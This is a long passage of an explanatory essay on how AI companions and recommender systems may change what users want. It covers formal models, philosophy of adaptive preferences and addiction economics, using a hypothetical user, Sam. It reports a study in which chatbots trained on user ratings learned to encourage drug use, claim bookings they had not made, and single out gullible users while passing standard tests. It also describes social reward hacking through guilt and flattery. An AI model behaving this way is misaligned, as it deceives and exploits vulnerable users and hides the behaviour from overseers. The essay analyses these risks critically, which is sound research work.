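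A ban on changing people's values would prevent this, but it would also stop the ship's navigator from getting Sam interested in the stars. Myopic reward makes a system less capable and still permits clickbait. Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right values, such as those the person would hold if fully informed and unbiased, but picking them is the original problem. Even if the designer picks the right values, an AI could push somebody away from them, as happened to Derek.

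Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (the "UD") if every reachable version of the person considers it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among such policies, ParetoUD picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This allows influence that every version welcomes, but where the versions disagree strongly, it may allow none. The ordinary Sam rates each evening of being drawn in 7 points below being let go, so the only acceptable companion is one that always lets go. Carroll and colleagues suggest that such a result may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system.

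Whether the cautious notions get Sam's case right seems to depend on the story attached to the numbers. Suppose the app instead urges Sam to go to choir practice. The ordinary Sam dreads it (−4) and is content at home (+3), while a Sam who has become a singer loves it (+8) and feels restless at home (−2). The numbers are the same as before, so under the cautious notions Sam still stays at home, which now seems wrong. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a different example, and conclude that the mathematics alone may not identify the right notion. The difference between the choir and the cliffhangers has to come from facts the model leaves out, such as how each want arose and whether Sam would endorse it on reflection.

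They remain cautiously optimistic. When a friend's values are changing, people usually find acceptable ways to help without a theory of which version of the friend to serve.

### Penalising shifts that look unsafe

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a check that a company could run before deploying a new recommender. The company would use past viewing records to train a model that predicts how people's preferences would change under the recommender. It would then compare the prediction with *safe shifts*, which are changes the designers are willing to trust. The designers don't have to define a bad shift, because they treat anything far from the safe ones as suspect and accept that this will penalise some harmless changes.

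In their model, a list of numbers *u*ₜ describes a person's preferences at time *t*, and a similar list *x*ₜ describes the item the person chose. The product *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ is the item's value to the person, which the model equates with engagement. The distance from a safe shift is then:

*D* = Σ E[*u*ₜ · *x*ₜ − *u*ₜ(safe) · *x*ₜ]

E is the expected value. The formula compares what the items are worth to a person after the recommender has changed what they want with what the same items would have been worth to them after a safe shift. If a feud clip is worth 8 to Sam after a month of watching such clips, but would have been worth 1 without that month, it adds 7 to the distance.

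The paper uses two versions of "safe". One is the person's initial preferences, *u*₀. The other is *natural preference shifts*, which are the changes that would have happened without the recommender's influence. During training, the recommender maximises the expected value of:

*u*ₜ · *x*ₜ + *ν*₁(*u*₀ · *x*ₜ) + *ν*₂(*u*ₜ(natural) · *x*ₜ)

The weights *ν*₁ and *ν*₂ set how much the safe preferences count. In the experiments, all three terms had equal weight. The simulated users all started with similar preferences, and each made ten choices. Users with certain other preferences chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The table gives average totals for recommenders that considered only the next choice (myopic) and recommenders that planned ahead.

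| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement by showing items that had slightly negative value under users' original preferences. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

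The penalised recommenders' higher sums aren't surprising, since they were trained to maximise that sum. A more informative result is that the method still worked when the recommender trained on a model learned from viewing records, without access to the rules that governed the simulated users. The sum was then 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. But Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation in which changing preferences would benefit the recommender, and they note that real settings may lack this property.

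A natural shift is also hard to define. The ideal in the 2022 paper is how people's preferences would develop if they could see all the available content and had full control over their choices. Nobody can observe that, so the paper uses a recommender that picks items at random as a substitute. This is at least possible to try with a video feed, but it makes little sense for a companion, because random replies would be gibberish. The baseline for Sam could be an evening with no app, an evening with a plainer chatbot, or the social life Sam had before the move, and each would give a different measure of the companion's influence. A natural shift also isn't always good. Sam, left alone in a new city and working nights, might naturally become more withdrawn.

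### Constructive Alignment

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) think that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in practice, and that no system people use regularly can avoid influencing them. They propose limiting and directing that influence. They base this proposal on three claims about preferences: people hold several layers of them at once, from urges to lasting values; they change over time; and people partly construct them by interacting with the world, including AI.

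An AI would still try to improve the person's wellbeing, but only by policies that satisfy five conditions, which Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences:

- *Inner coherence*: the AI shouldn't create too much conflict between the layers, for example between tonight's urge and a long-term commitment.
- *Reflective endorsement*: the person should still approve of what happened when looking back at the end.
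- *Bounded influence*: the AI should shift preferences only so far and so fast.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the AI shouldn't make factual errors worse where they affect what the person wants.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should keep the person's options open.

Bounded influence is the closest to the safe-shifts penalty. At each time *t*, it measures the distance Δ(*t*) between the preferences expected under the AI's policy and those expected under a baseline policy. Two limits apply:

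Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ*ₘₐₓ for every *t*

*B* is a budget for the total influence, and *δ*ₘₐₓ limits how far preferences may be from the baseline at any one time. In Sam's case, the ordinary state counts as 0, the attached state counts as 1, and letting go is the baseline. Each evening of drawing in leaves Sam one unit from the baseline, so five evenings use 5 units of the budget. A budget of 2 would allow two such evenings, and any *δ*ₘₐₓ below 1 would allow none.

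Reflective endorsement would not be enough to protect Sam. Kanwal and Tran assess it from the person's preferences at the end of the period, and if Sam had been drawn in for five evenings and become attached, Sam would approve of all five. Final reward has the same weakness, so most of the protection has to come from bounded influence. Epistemic integrity could help if the attachment depends on a false belief, such as that the navigator suffers when Sam logs off.

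Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their framework leaves open the size of the budget, the measure of distance and the baseline. They suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting. For an AI tutor, it might be a human tutor. For someone whose existing path includes addiction, no intervention would be a poor baseline. The proposal is therefore more useful for identifying the decisions designers have to make than for settling them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends this line of work from one person to whole populations, where norms change as well as individual wants.

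### Chatbots trained on simulated users

The DR-MDP results concern ideal maximisers, and real training might never find the strategies they describe. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this on chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Some of these users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs, and rated encouragement highly. Others asked it to book a ticket, and disliked hearing that the booking had failed. At first the model behaved well in almost all cases. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use and reporting bookings it had not made.

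Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users reward encouragement, and gave them background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a company could easily have missed the change.

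The attempted remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

Most of this exploits wants and weaknesses that the users already had. The setting closest to a preference shift involved people who were undecided about something risky, such as trying a cigarette. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which raised their later ratings, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. They also rewarded the chatbot over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. In theory, longer horizons can make influence more rewarding,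 but this was a weak test because training over longer horizons was unstable.

The study involved no real people, so it shows what behaviour training can produce when some users reward harmful replies, but not how many users do. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update later showed that ratings from real users can also favour a harmful version of a model.

### Social reward hacking

A companion can influence people in ways that a feed mostly can't, because people respond to it socially. In AI safety, *reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't want, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) uses *social reward hacking* for an AI's use of social cues to shape what people want and how they see things, in ways that raise the AI's short-term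 reward but harm people's long-term psychological wellbeing. The reward might come from longer conversations, more personal disclosure or higher ratings.

Their examples include flattery and emotional appeals that discourage people from ending the relationship. If the navigator told Sam it had been lonely all day, Sam might stay another hour out of guilt, and after some weeks might want to be needed. This would be social reward hacking if it raised the companion's reward and left Sam worse off. A companion that made Sam fonder of it and happier would not meet the definition.

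The behaviour can be a by-product of training or a deliberate design choice. Kirk and colleagues suggest it may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people can at least recognise and guard against a deliberate threat. They also note that researchers had done surprisingly little empirical work on how contact with AI changes people's preferences.

### What deployed systems show

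The formal results prove that an incentive to change people can exist, but they don't show how strongly deployed systems act on it or how much anyone's wants have changed. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice. Companies have since published more about how they train for engagement, but these reports mostly measure behaviour rather than preferences.

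The most detailed account for companions is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained its main reward model on annotators' choices of the more engaging reply, then used reinforcement learning to improve one reply at a time, with the earlier conversation fixed. It selected training examples partly by predicting whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

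Training on single replies gives a model no direct reward for making somebody want more company next week. But Meta also compared each new version with the previous one in a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight versions it tested after the public launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, which is how much the people who used them did so. Choosing between versions by a week's engagement could favour one that makes people want more, even if no step of the training was meant to do that.

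The gains may also have come from people preferring characters who stayed in character, since the share of replies that followed a character's instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8% over the same project. Engagement figures can't distinguish this from a change in what people wanted, and Nie and colleagues report no measure of such a change. They did find a limit to optimisation when one version beat its predecessor in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on user conversations, but depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team then aimed to keep the win rate below 65%. This rule helps prevent a flawed reward model from reducing engagement, but it doesn't protect users when the reward model works.

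Feeds raise the same difficulty. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender trained by reinforcement learning directly on users' behaviour, on the grounds that such signals "directly reflect real user preferences". In an A/B test, this training increased time in the app by 0.3% and viewing time by 0.6%. These small effects don't show that the feed has little influence on preferences, because both groups used a recommender and any shift common to both would not appear in the comparison.

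Behaviour can also change a lot without a change in underlying wants. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large experiment in which a short-video platform showed people sleep reminders to reduce late-night use. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. They attribute this to an existing demand for the kind of content the campaign promoted. The recommender had rarely shown such content before, and people's responses to the campaign changed what it recommended. If they are right, the want already existed, but anyone who saw only the usage figures might have concluded that the platform had created it.

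To measure a preference shift, researchers have to assign people to different systems at random and measure what they want separately from how much they use the system. The four-week trial with UK adults did this for AI companions by tracking people's desire for AI company over time.

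## Wants that adapt to a lack of options

Even if a trial showed that Sam's wants had changed, it would not show that the change was bad. People also change what they want because of what they can't have, even when no AI is involved. Suppose Sam used to miss talking to friends but, a year after the move, says human company isn't worth the trouble. Sam's stated preference now matches the usage record, so a company that compared the two would find nothing wrong.

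Philosophers call a want like this an *adaptive preference*, a preference shaped by the options a person has or believes they have. They disagree about whether such preferences are a problem and, if so, why.

### The fox and the grapes

The term comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, whose book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a hungry fox that can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster was criticising the version of utilitarianism that judges social choices by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox is no loss to the fox, because it doesn't want them. But it thinks they are sour only because it is convinced it can't have them. In the title chapter, Elster asks why wants should decide which options people get if the options have already shaped the wants.

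In his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, the philosopher Richard Holton identifies two objections to the theory. The first is that it gives no guidance if wants adapt completely, since any decision would then satisfy them. The second is that satisfying an adapted want doesn't seem good enough, because the fox would still have done better with the grapes. The first objection also applies to companion apps. If users came to want whatever their companion offered, every companion would get high satisfaction scores, and no one could use the scores to tell good companions from bad ones.

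Elster objects to only some kinds of adjustment. A Stoic or a Buddhist may decide to want only what is available and then work at it, which Elster calls *character planning*. The fox's desire changes without such a decision, through a psychological mechanism that works "behind his back". But Elster warns that character planning has limits, and admits that his earlier work was too enthusiastic about it. Some states, such as sleep for an insomniac, are hard to reach by trying, and Sam may not be able to stop missing people just by resolving to.

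Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning through experience and from manipulation by another person. Changes that come from learning tend to be irreversible, whereas adaptive preferences can switch back when the options do. For example, someone may prefer the city while living there and the country after moving there. Sam's remark could have come from any of these three processes.

### Contentment under deprivation

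The economist Amartya Sen came to the idea of adaptation by asking how to measure wellbeing. Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes one of his examples, a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 45.6% of widowers rated their own health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows in the region tended to have worse health and nutrition. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation express less dissatisfaction, so a measure based on dissatisfaction won't show how badly off they are. The survey alone can't prove that the widows had adapted, since some may have been unwilling to complain to an interviewer.

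The philosopher Martha Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh, India, that had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't consider their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They were more discontented than before, but happy with the improvements and unwilling to go back. Their earlier lack of complaint was therefore poor evidence that they had been doing well.

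Nussbaum thinks Elster's suspicion of adaptation is too sweeping. Children who want to fly like birds give up the idea, and are probably better off for it. Nussbaum herself gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. Like the fox, they gave up a want because they couldn't satisfy it, without planning to change. She thinks clean water is different from flying because people have a right to it. So criticising an adaptive preference requires an account of which goods are central to a human life. She adds that the lack of such a good matters in itself, even if nobody minds it.

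Human company is a strong candidate for a central good. But Nussbaum wants politics to secure *capabilities*, or real opportunities, and to leave people free not to use them. Nussbaum would have little reason to object if Sam could see friends on any free evening and chose the cargo ship instead, but she would have more reason if Sam had nobody to see.

How common such adaptation is remains uncertain. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, cites a study of British people born in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether 16-year-olds stayed in full-time education when they had the option. It also cites a review of research on poorer countries that found only limited evidence that people's wants adapt in this way.

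### Khader's account and three ways to misjudge people

The philosopher Serene Khader, in a 2011 book on women's empowerment, defines an adaptive preference in terms of *flourishing*, or living well. In the version LibreTexts quotes, the preference is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that don't support flourishing, and we don't think the person would have formed it in better ones. The person may be aware of the preference and may be reasoning well about bad options.

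Khader also describes three mistakes that outsiders make, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* sets out. All three are easy to make about Sam:

- Outsiders may take a lack of options for a want. Sam finishes work at seven in the morning, when few people are free. "Not worth the trouble" may be an accurate report of how much trouble it is, from someone who would happily go to a party next door.
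- They may overlook a trade-off. Sam may have accepted a lonely year because the night job pays off a debt.
- They may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. Some people need little company, and a long story about a ship's crew can be a serious hobby.

The review is largely admiring but questions why Khader calls a preference adaptive when someone is choosing sensibly in bad conditions. If Sam's choice is reasonable, the conditions are at fault and the preference may be fine.

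### Colburn, Bruckner and Dorsey

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, tries to explain what is wrong with what happened to the fox without condemning character planning. Being unconscious can't be the whole fault, he argues, because people form most of their wants unconsciously, including the wish for food or sleep. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Autonomous people decide for themselves what is valuable and live by that decision.
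2. People don't decide for themselves when they are under *covert influence*, which means that the true explanation of what they want has to stay hidden from them, because it would stop being the explanation if they knew it.
3. Adaptive preferences always result from covert influence.
4. So adaptive preferences undermine autonomy.

Colburn illustrates covert influence with a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. The audience come out wanting ice cream and believing they want it for its taste. If they learned about the frames, they might still want some, but they would need another reason. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing the grapes are sour once it realises that its only reason for thinking so is that they are out of reach. Character planners are aware of what they are doing, so for Colburn their planning is never covert.

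The third premise is the weakest. Adults who once wanted to fly can say exactly why they stopped, and the explanation still holds once they know it. Either their not wanting to fly isn't an adaptive preference in Colburn's sense, or some adaptive preferences don't depend on covert influence. Either way, covert influence applies to fewer wants than the word "adaptive" suggests.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences as rational and worth pursuing. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, quotes his test, which is that a preference is rational if the person would "endorse it upon reflection" after examining it. The argument can be put like this:

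1. What matters is whether a person can autonomously keep a preference, even if they didn't acquire it autonomously.
2. People can autonomously keep a preference if, on reflection, they would identify with it and with their reasons for it.
3. Many adaptive preferences would pass that test.
4. So many adaptive preferences are rational and give people real reasons to act.

Breakey supports the first premise with the case of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make money from her. As an adult she is free of them and loves the game. Stopping her from playing would harm her, whatever her parents did. The second premise is more difficult because, as with Kanwal and Tran's reflective endorsement, the influence may have shaped the judgement that approves of it. Hardly anyone could take a test that required full information instead. Any practical test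 of endorsement depends partly on how much reflection is enough and whether a desire about one's own desires has special authority.

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no position on whether the usual examples are problematic. He argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. Nussbaum's examples can be used to support this conclusion:

1. If adaptation itself were the fault, it would count against every preference that people formed by adapting.
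2. It doesn't count against giving up the wish to fly.
3. The cases that do seem bad involve something else that is bad, such as hunger, abuse or a false belief.
4. So the other thing explains what is wrong.

One reply, made in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), is that adaptation is faulty only when it involves an error in reasoning. Suppose a buyer with a long commute ranks fuel efficiency above an elegant interior, then learns that the efficient car isn't available. It makes sense to buy the elegant car, but not to decide that efficiency matters less, because the commute is as long as before. Similarly, night work gives Sam a reason to stop looking for company but no reason to think that people are dull.

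This reply seems right but incomplete, and accepting it means conceding much of Dorsey's point. The fact that Sam's want is adaptive doesn't show that anything is wrong with it, but it is a reason to check for self-deception, covert influence or a serious lack.

### Three causes of Sam's change

Sam's remark could have at least three causes. Sam may have no one else to spend time with, Sam's social skill or patience may have faded from lack of use, or the companion may have disparaged other people. None of these philosophers was writing about AI companions, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their accounts.

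| Account | No company to be had | Skill or patience has faded | Companion has run people down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | Objects if the change happened behind Sam's back | Probably not sour grapes, if company really has become harder | Treats manipulation as a separate problem |
| Sen and Nussbaum | Object to the lack, however content Sam is | Object if Sam can no longer manage company | Object if Sam no longer has a real chance of company |
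| Khader | Objects if Sam is living badly and would choose otherwise in better conditions | Same condition | Same condition |
| Colburn | Objects if Sam's reason wouldn't survive knowing the cause | Usually no objection | Objects if the remarks work only while Sam is unaware of their effect |
| Bruckner | Accepts the want if Sam would endorse it | Accepts it if Sam would endorse it, which is doubtful | Accepts it if Sam would endorse it, perhaps even on false beliefs |
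| Dorsey | Any fault lies in something other than adaptation | Same | Same, and false beliefs are an obvious candidate |

**No company to be had.** Sam looked for friends for some months, found nobody who was awake at the right times, and stopped wanting to look. How to interpret this change depends largely on what Sam now believes. Sam could think "With these shifts it isn't worth it" and know exactly where that judgement came from. "People are boring anyway" is closer to the fox deciding that the grapes are sour. Breakey similarly distinguishes between deciding that something isn't worth wanting in one's own situation and deciding that it isn't desirable at all. He also describes *resignation*, in which people still have the want but have come to think that their happiness is impossible or doesn't count. Sam might say the same words out of resignation and be miserable.

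The companion could become partly responsible for how long Sam's lack of options lasts, even though it isn't to blame for the move or the night shifts. For example, it could send a cliffhanger on Sam's one free evening, when the local choir meets.

**Skill or patience has faded.** The ship's navigator never interrupts or gets in a bad mood, and remembers every detail of the plot. After a year with the navigator, Sam finds colleagues slow and tiring. Company now takes more effort, so the remark may be true. This is hardly adaptation to a lack of options, because the colleagues are still there and it is Sam who has changed.

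Colburn's account gives little reason to object to this change, because the cause went unnoticed but didn't have to. If somebody told Sam that the impatience came from lack of practice, Sam could agree and still find people tiring. Bruckner's test is more demanding here, because Sam might well respond to that explanation by wanting to be patient again.

Whether the companion is to blame depends on what Sam would have done without it. If Sam would have spent those evenings alone, the skill would have faded anyway. If the role-play replaced phone calls to old friends, the companion contributed to the loss, even if its designers only wanted it to be pleasant. Trials that measure whether AI use displaces human contact could show which case is more common.

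**The companion has disparaged other people.** When colleagues invite Sam to breakfast, the companion remarks that they are probably just being polite. After enough remarks like this, Sam stops accepting. If Sam comes to believe that nobody wants Sam around, Sam has adapted to a lack of options that exists only in Sam's mind. The case is closer to plain deception if Sam concludes instead that people aren't worth knowing.

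Colburn's verdict depends on how the remarks influence Sam. A companion that openly argued that Sam's colleagues were unreliable might be wrong, but Sam could examine the argument. Passing remarks are harder to examine. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which an advertisement links a brand of cosmetics to an unconscious desire for adventure. If the advertisement stated outright that adventurous people should buy the brand, it would sound ridiculous and fail. "Your colleagues don't like you, so stay here with me" might fail for the same reason, while months of small hints might succeed. Colburn offers the absence of covert influence only as a necessary condition for independence, so an open lie could still be objectionable on other grounds.

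In this case the system clearly bears blame, even if nobody at the company intended it, because its conduct induced the want by giving Sam a false picture of other people. If the remarks also keep Sam subscribed and make Sam lose friends, they meet the definition of exploitation. Blame is less clear when Sam complains that old friends never cared and a sycophantic companion only agrees.

Elster's point about reversibility gives a rough way to tell the causes apart. Suppose Sam moves to day shifts and a colleague suggests lunch. If the only problem was a lack of company, Sam's interest should return fairly soon. If Sam is out of practice, it may return after several tiring lunches. If the companion has spoken badly of other people, Sam may refuse to go at all until something corrects the false beliefs about them. The causes will often be mixed, since a person with no company gets no practice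 and has nobody whose behaviour would contradict the companion.

### When the lack is permanent

Sam could change jobs, but a person whose illness keeps them at home for good, or whose husband has died, can't get back what they have lost, and adapting may be the wisest thing they can do. Breakey calls this *Hellenistic adaptation*, after the Stoics and Epicureans, who thought that happiness depends on having wants one can satisfy. He gives four reasons for giving up a want that is unlikely to be satisfied. Failing to get something is disappointing, depending on luck for it is stressful, the wanting itself can be painful, and it competes with other wants for time and effort.

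These are good reasons. A man who can no longer leave his flat may stop wishing he could climb mountains and come to enjoy an interactive story about an expedition. A widow who used to talk over the day with her husband at dinner may come to like talking it over with a chatbot. Both know why their wants changed, and both would probably endorse the change. Encouraging them to keep yearning would only make them unhappier. Nussbaum's remarks about flying suggest she could agree about the mountains, though she would still count the loss of a central good as a loss.

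But people can easily misjudge how much they have lost for good. The illness that rules out climbing still allows visitors, and the widow could have dinner with a neighbour even though she can't have her husband back. If a housebound man has no visitors because nobody has arranged any, other people could end that part of his isolation. Breakey accepts that adaptation can go wrong when people are mistaken about their opportunities, and he expects only accurate and informed adaptation to survive reflection. A companion that helped the widow stop waiting for her husband would be helping her adapt, but it would be encouraging a mistake if it left her thinking she was finished with people altogether.

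The Stoic argument is also a reason to be cautious about the chatbot. Breakey quotes Epictetus, who taught that anyone who can give you what you want or take it away is your master. The company behind the chatbot can change its personality, raise its price or shut it down. By this reasoning, the widow is safer coming to like an evening's conversation, which several people or products could provide, than coming to need one particular character.

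### Serving the want without accepting the lack

Satisfying an adaptive preference can be right even when it would be wrong to leave the lack that produced it. Sam's want is a reason to provide the role-play tonight, because the role-play gives Sam some pleasure and withholding it wouldn't give Sam a friend. But Sam has the want partly because friends weren't available, so satisfying it doesn't show that Sam is no worse off without them.

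Breakey similarly distinguishes between consent and distribution. An adaptive preference gives a person genuine reasons to accept or refuse what others propose to do to them. But it is a poor guide to how a society should distribute opportunities, because it made sense in one person's circumstances, which other people may not share. Sam can therefore consent to an evening with the ship's crew, and nobody needs to overrule that choice. But a city council would be wrong to treat a thousand such evenings as proof that night workers don't need anywhere to meet.

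Some defenders of utilitarianism think their theory can account for this. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) argues that critics have misunderstood what a preference is, and that a theory based on satisfying preferences can itself explain why deprived women are badly off. One way is to count how people rank options they don't have, such as an evening with a friend in Sam's case. This works well when Sam would still rather see a friend and has only stopped hoping to. If the preference itself has changed, the theory also needs an account such as Nussbaum's or Khader's.

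Satisfying a want that comes from a lack of options can help to keep that lack in place. Suppose a care home gives its residents AI companions, finds that they complain less about loneliness, and cuts its visiting hours to save money. The residents may be right to enjoy the companions, and taking the companions away would be unkind. But the home has used the residents' contentment to justify isolating them further, and if they keep adapting, they may not complain about that either.

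## How use today raises demand tomorrow

A want can also grow because a person keeps acting on it. After forty evenings aboard the cargo ship, Sam may want the forty-first more than the first, even if Sam has friends nearby and the companion never asked anyone to stay. Economists have modelled this for decades, mostly with smokers and drinkers in mind. They agree that past use can raise present demand, but disagree about whether the resulting heavy use is a mistake.

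### The far-sighted addict

The standard model comes from Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. It keeps a running total of a person's past use, the *habit stock*, which grows with new use and fades with time:

Change in *S* = *c* − *δS*

*S* is the habit stock, *c* is current use and *δ* is the share of the stock that fades each period. A fuller version also lets people spend money to make the stock fade faster. Suppose Sam spends an hour with the companion every evening and half the stock fades each day. The stock is 1 after the first evening, 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third, and it levels off at 2. If Sam stops, the stock halves every day.

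Addiction requires that a larger stock raises the marginal value of use, which is the value of having a little more. But this isn't sufficient, because a far-sighted person also considers what tonight's use will do to later evenings. If each addition to the stock does more harm than the last, the cost of using rises along with the pull. Becker and Murphy show that more use today leads to more use tomorrow only when:

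(*σ* + 2*δ*) × *P* > *H*

*P* is how strongly the stock raises the marginal value of use, *H* is how quickly the harm from extra stock increases, and *σ* is how heavily the person discounts the future. People who care less about the future are more prone to addiction. Addiction is also more likely when the stock fades quickly, because the harm from today's use doesn't last as long.

The model can have a tipping point. Someone whose stock is below it gradually stops using, while someone whose stock is above it uses more until their use settles at a high level. A temporary shock can therefore have permanent effects. Becker and Murphy give the example of a soldier who takes up heroin or drink under the stress of the Vietnam War and remains addicted at home, though they add that most veterans gave up drugs after returning. The lonely months after the move could take Sam past a tipping point in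 the same way, and Sam might still spend every free evening with the ship's crew even after making friends.

In Becker and Murphy's model, the addict foresees the whole path, including the growing stock, and chooses it because the alternatives look worse. Becker and Murphy accept that real addicts are often miserable, but reply that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be unhappier still if somebody stopped them. On this view, a far-sighted addict needs accurate information but no protection from the product. In the terms of Carroll and colleagues' model of changing wants, such an addict maximises real-time reward, knowing how it will change them. The difference is that Sam, rather than the companion, makes the plan.

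Some evidence suggests that addicts look ahead. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that, eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, cigarette consumption per person in the United States was 34% lower because of new health information. People who cared only about the next cigarette would not have responded to a risk decades away.

But the model's definition of rationality is weak, as Becker and Murphy acknowledge. People can discount the future as heavily as they like, so someone who ignores tomorrow completely can still count as rational. The conclusion that Sam isn't making a mistake therefore follows partly from the definition. The model also assumes that people who plan to stop at eleven will still want to stop when eleven comes.

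### Plans that people break

Present bias leads people to break such plans. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, add it to Becker and Murphy's model. Leaving out ordinary discounting, a person with present bias values a plan at:

Value now + *β* × (total value later)

*β* is a number between 0 and 1, and a lower *β* means a stronger bias. Suppose Sam's *β* is 0.5, and an evening of escape gives Sam 5 units of pleasure that night but 8 units of harm the next day, through tiredness and neglected errands. On Tuesday evening, Sam counts the next day's harm at half, so the escape looks worth 5 − 4 = 1 and Sam opens the app. On Monday, both the pleasure and the harm were still in the future, so Sam counted both at half. The same evening looked worth 0.5 × (5 − 8) = −1.5, and Sam would have welcomed a limit on Tuesday's use.

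Now let a habit form, so that the pleasure rises to 6 and the cost to 10:

| | Pleasure tonight | Cost tomorrow | Value as it looks tonight | Value as it looked the day before | Value with both days counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the habit | 5 | 8 | 1 | −1.5 | −3 |
| With the habit | 6 | 10 | 1 | −2 | −4 |

Tonight's pull is still 1, but the net loss has grown from 3 to 4. Sam is no keener to open the app than before, so a company watching Sam's behaviour would see no sign that the evenings were doing Sam more harm.

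A *β* of 0.5 keeps the arithmetic simple, but implies a stronger bias than most of the estimates Gruber and Köszegi discuss. They infer a *β* of at least 0.7 from experiments with small rewards a week apart, and mention another economist's estimate of 0.6. With a *β* of 0.7, Sam would resist an evening that caused 8 units of later harm, since 5 − 5.6 is negative. Sam would still give in to one that caused 7, and regret it.

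In this model, any use beyond what the person would have chosen in advance is a mistake. The model of the moreish video feed led to a similar conclusion because it gave no weight to the impulsive self's enjoyment. Here the evening is a loss even when Sam's pleasure is counted in full.

The usual reason for letting Sam's judgement on Monday override the one on Tuesday is that Sam weighs Tuesday and Wednesday equally on every earlier day, and gives Tuesday extra weight only when it arrives. That seems a good reason but not a conclusive one, because Sam may be rested and cheerful on Monday and forget how bad a Tuesday night can be. A limit set in that mood could take away an evening that Sam badly needs.

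How people respond to present bias depends on whether they know they have it. Gruber and Köszegi call people *sophisticated* if they foresee their own lapses and *naive* if they don't. A sophisticated Sam would look for a way to be held to the plan, while a naive Sam would expect to have no trouble tomorrow. Gruber and Köszegi give examples of both among smokers. In one study, participants tore up a dollar bill for each cigarette beyond their daily limit, which would be pointless for anyone who could simply keep to a plan. In another, 56% of high-school seniors who smoked said they wouldn't be smoking in five years, but only 31% of those seniors had quit by then.

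People can look ahead and still have present bias. Using American mothers' birth records from 1989 to 1996, Gruber and Köszegi found that women smoked less after their state passed a cigarette tax increase but before it took effect. Becker and Murphy's model predicts this, since smoking less now makes it easier to smoke less when the price goes up. But people with present bias would also cut back early, and the data weren't precise enough to tell the two models apart.

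The choice of model still greatly affects what a government should do. If smokers are far-sighted and consistent, the only reason to tax cigarettes is the harm smoking does to other people. If smokers have present bias, they also harm their future selves, and Gruber and Köszegi call this harm *internalities*. They estimate it at around $30 a pack, about 100 times the harm to others. Not all of that is a mistake, but even a modest bias would justify a tax at least a dollar a pack higher.

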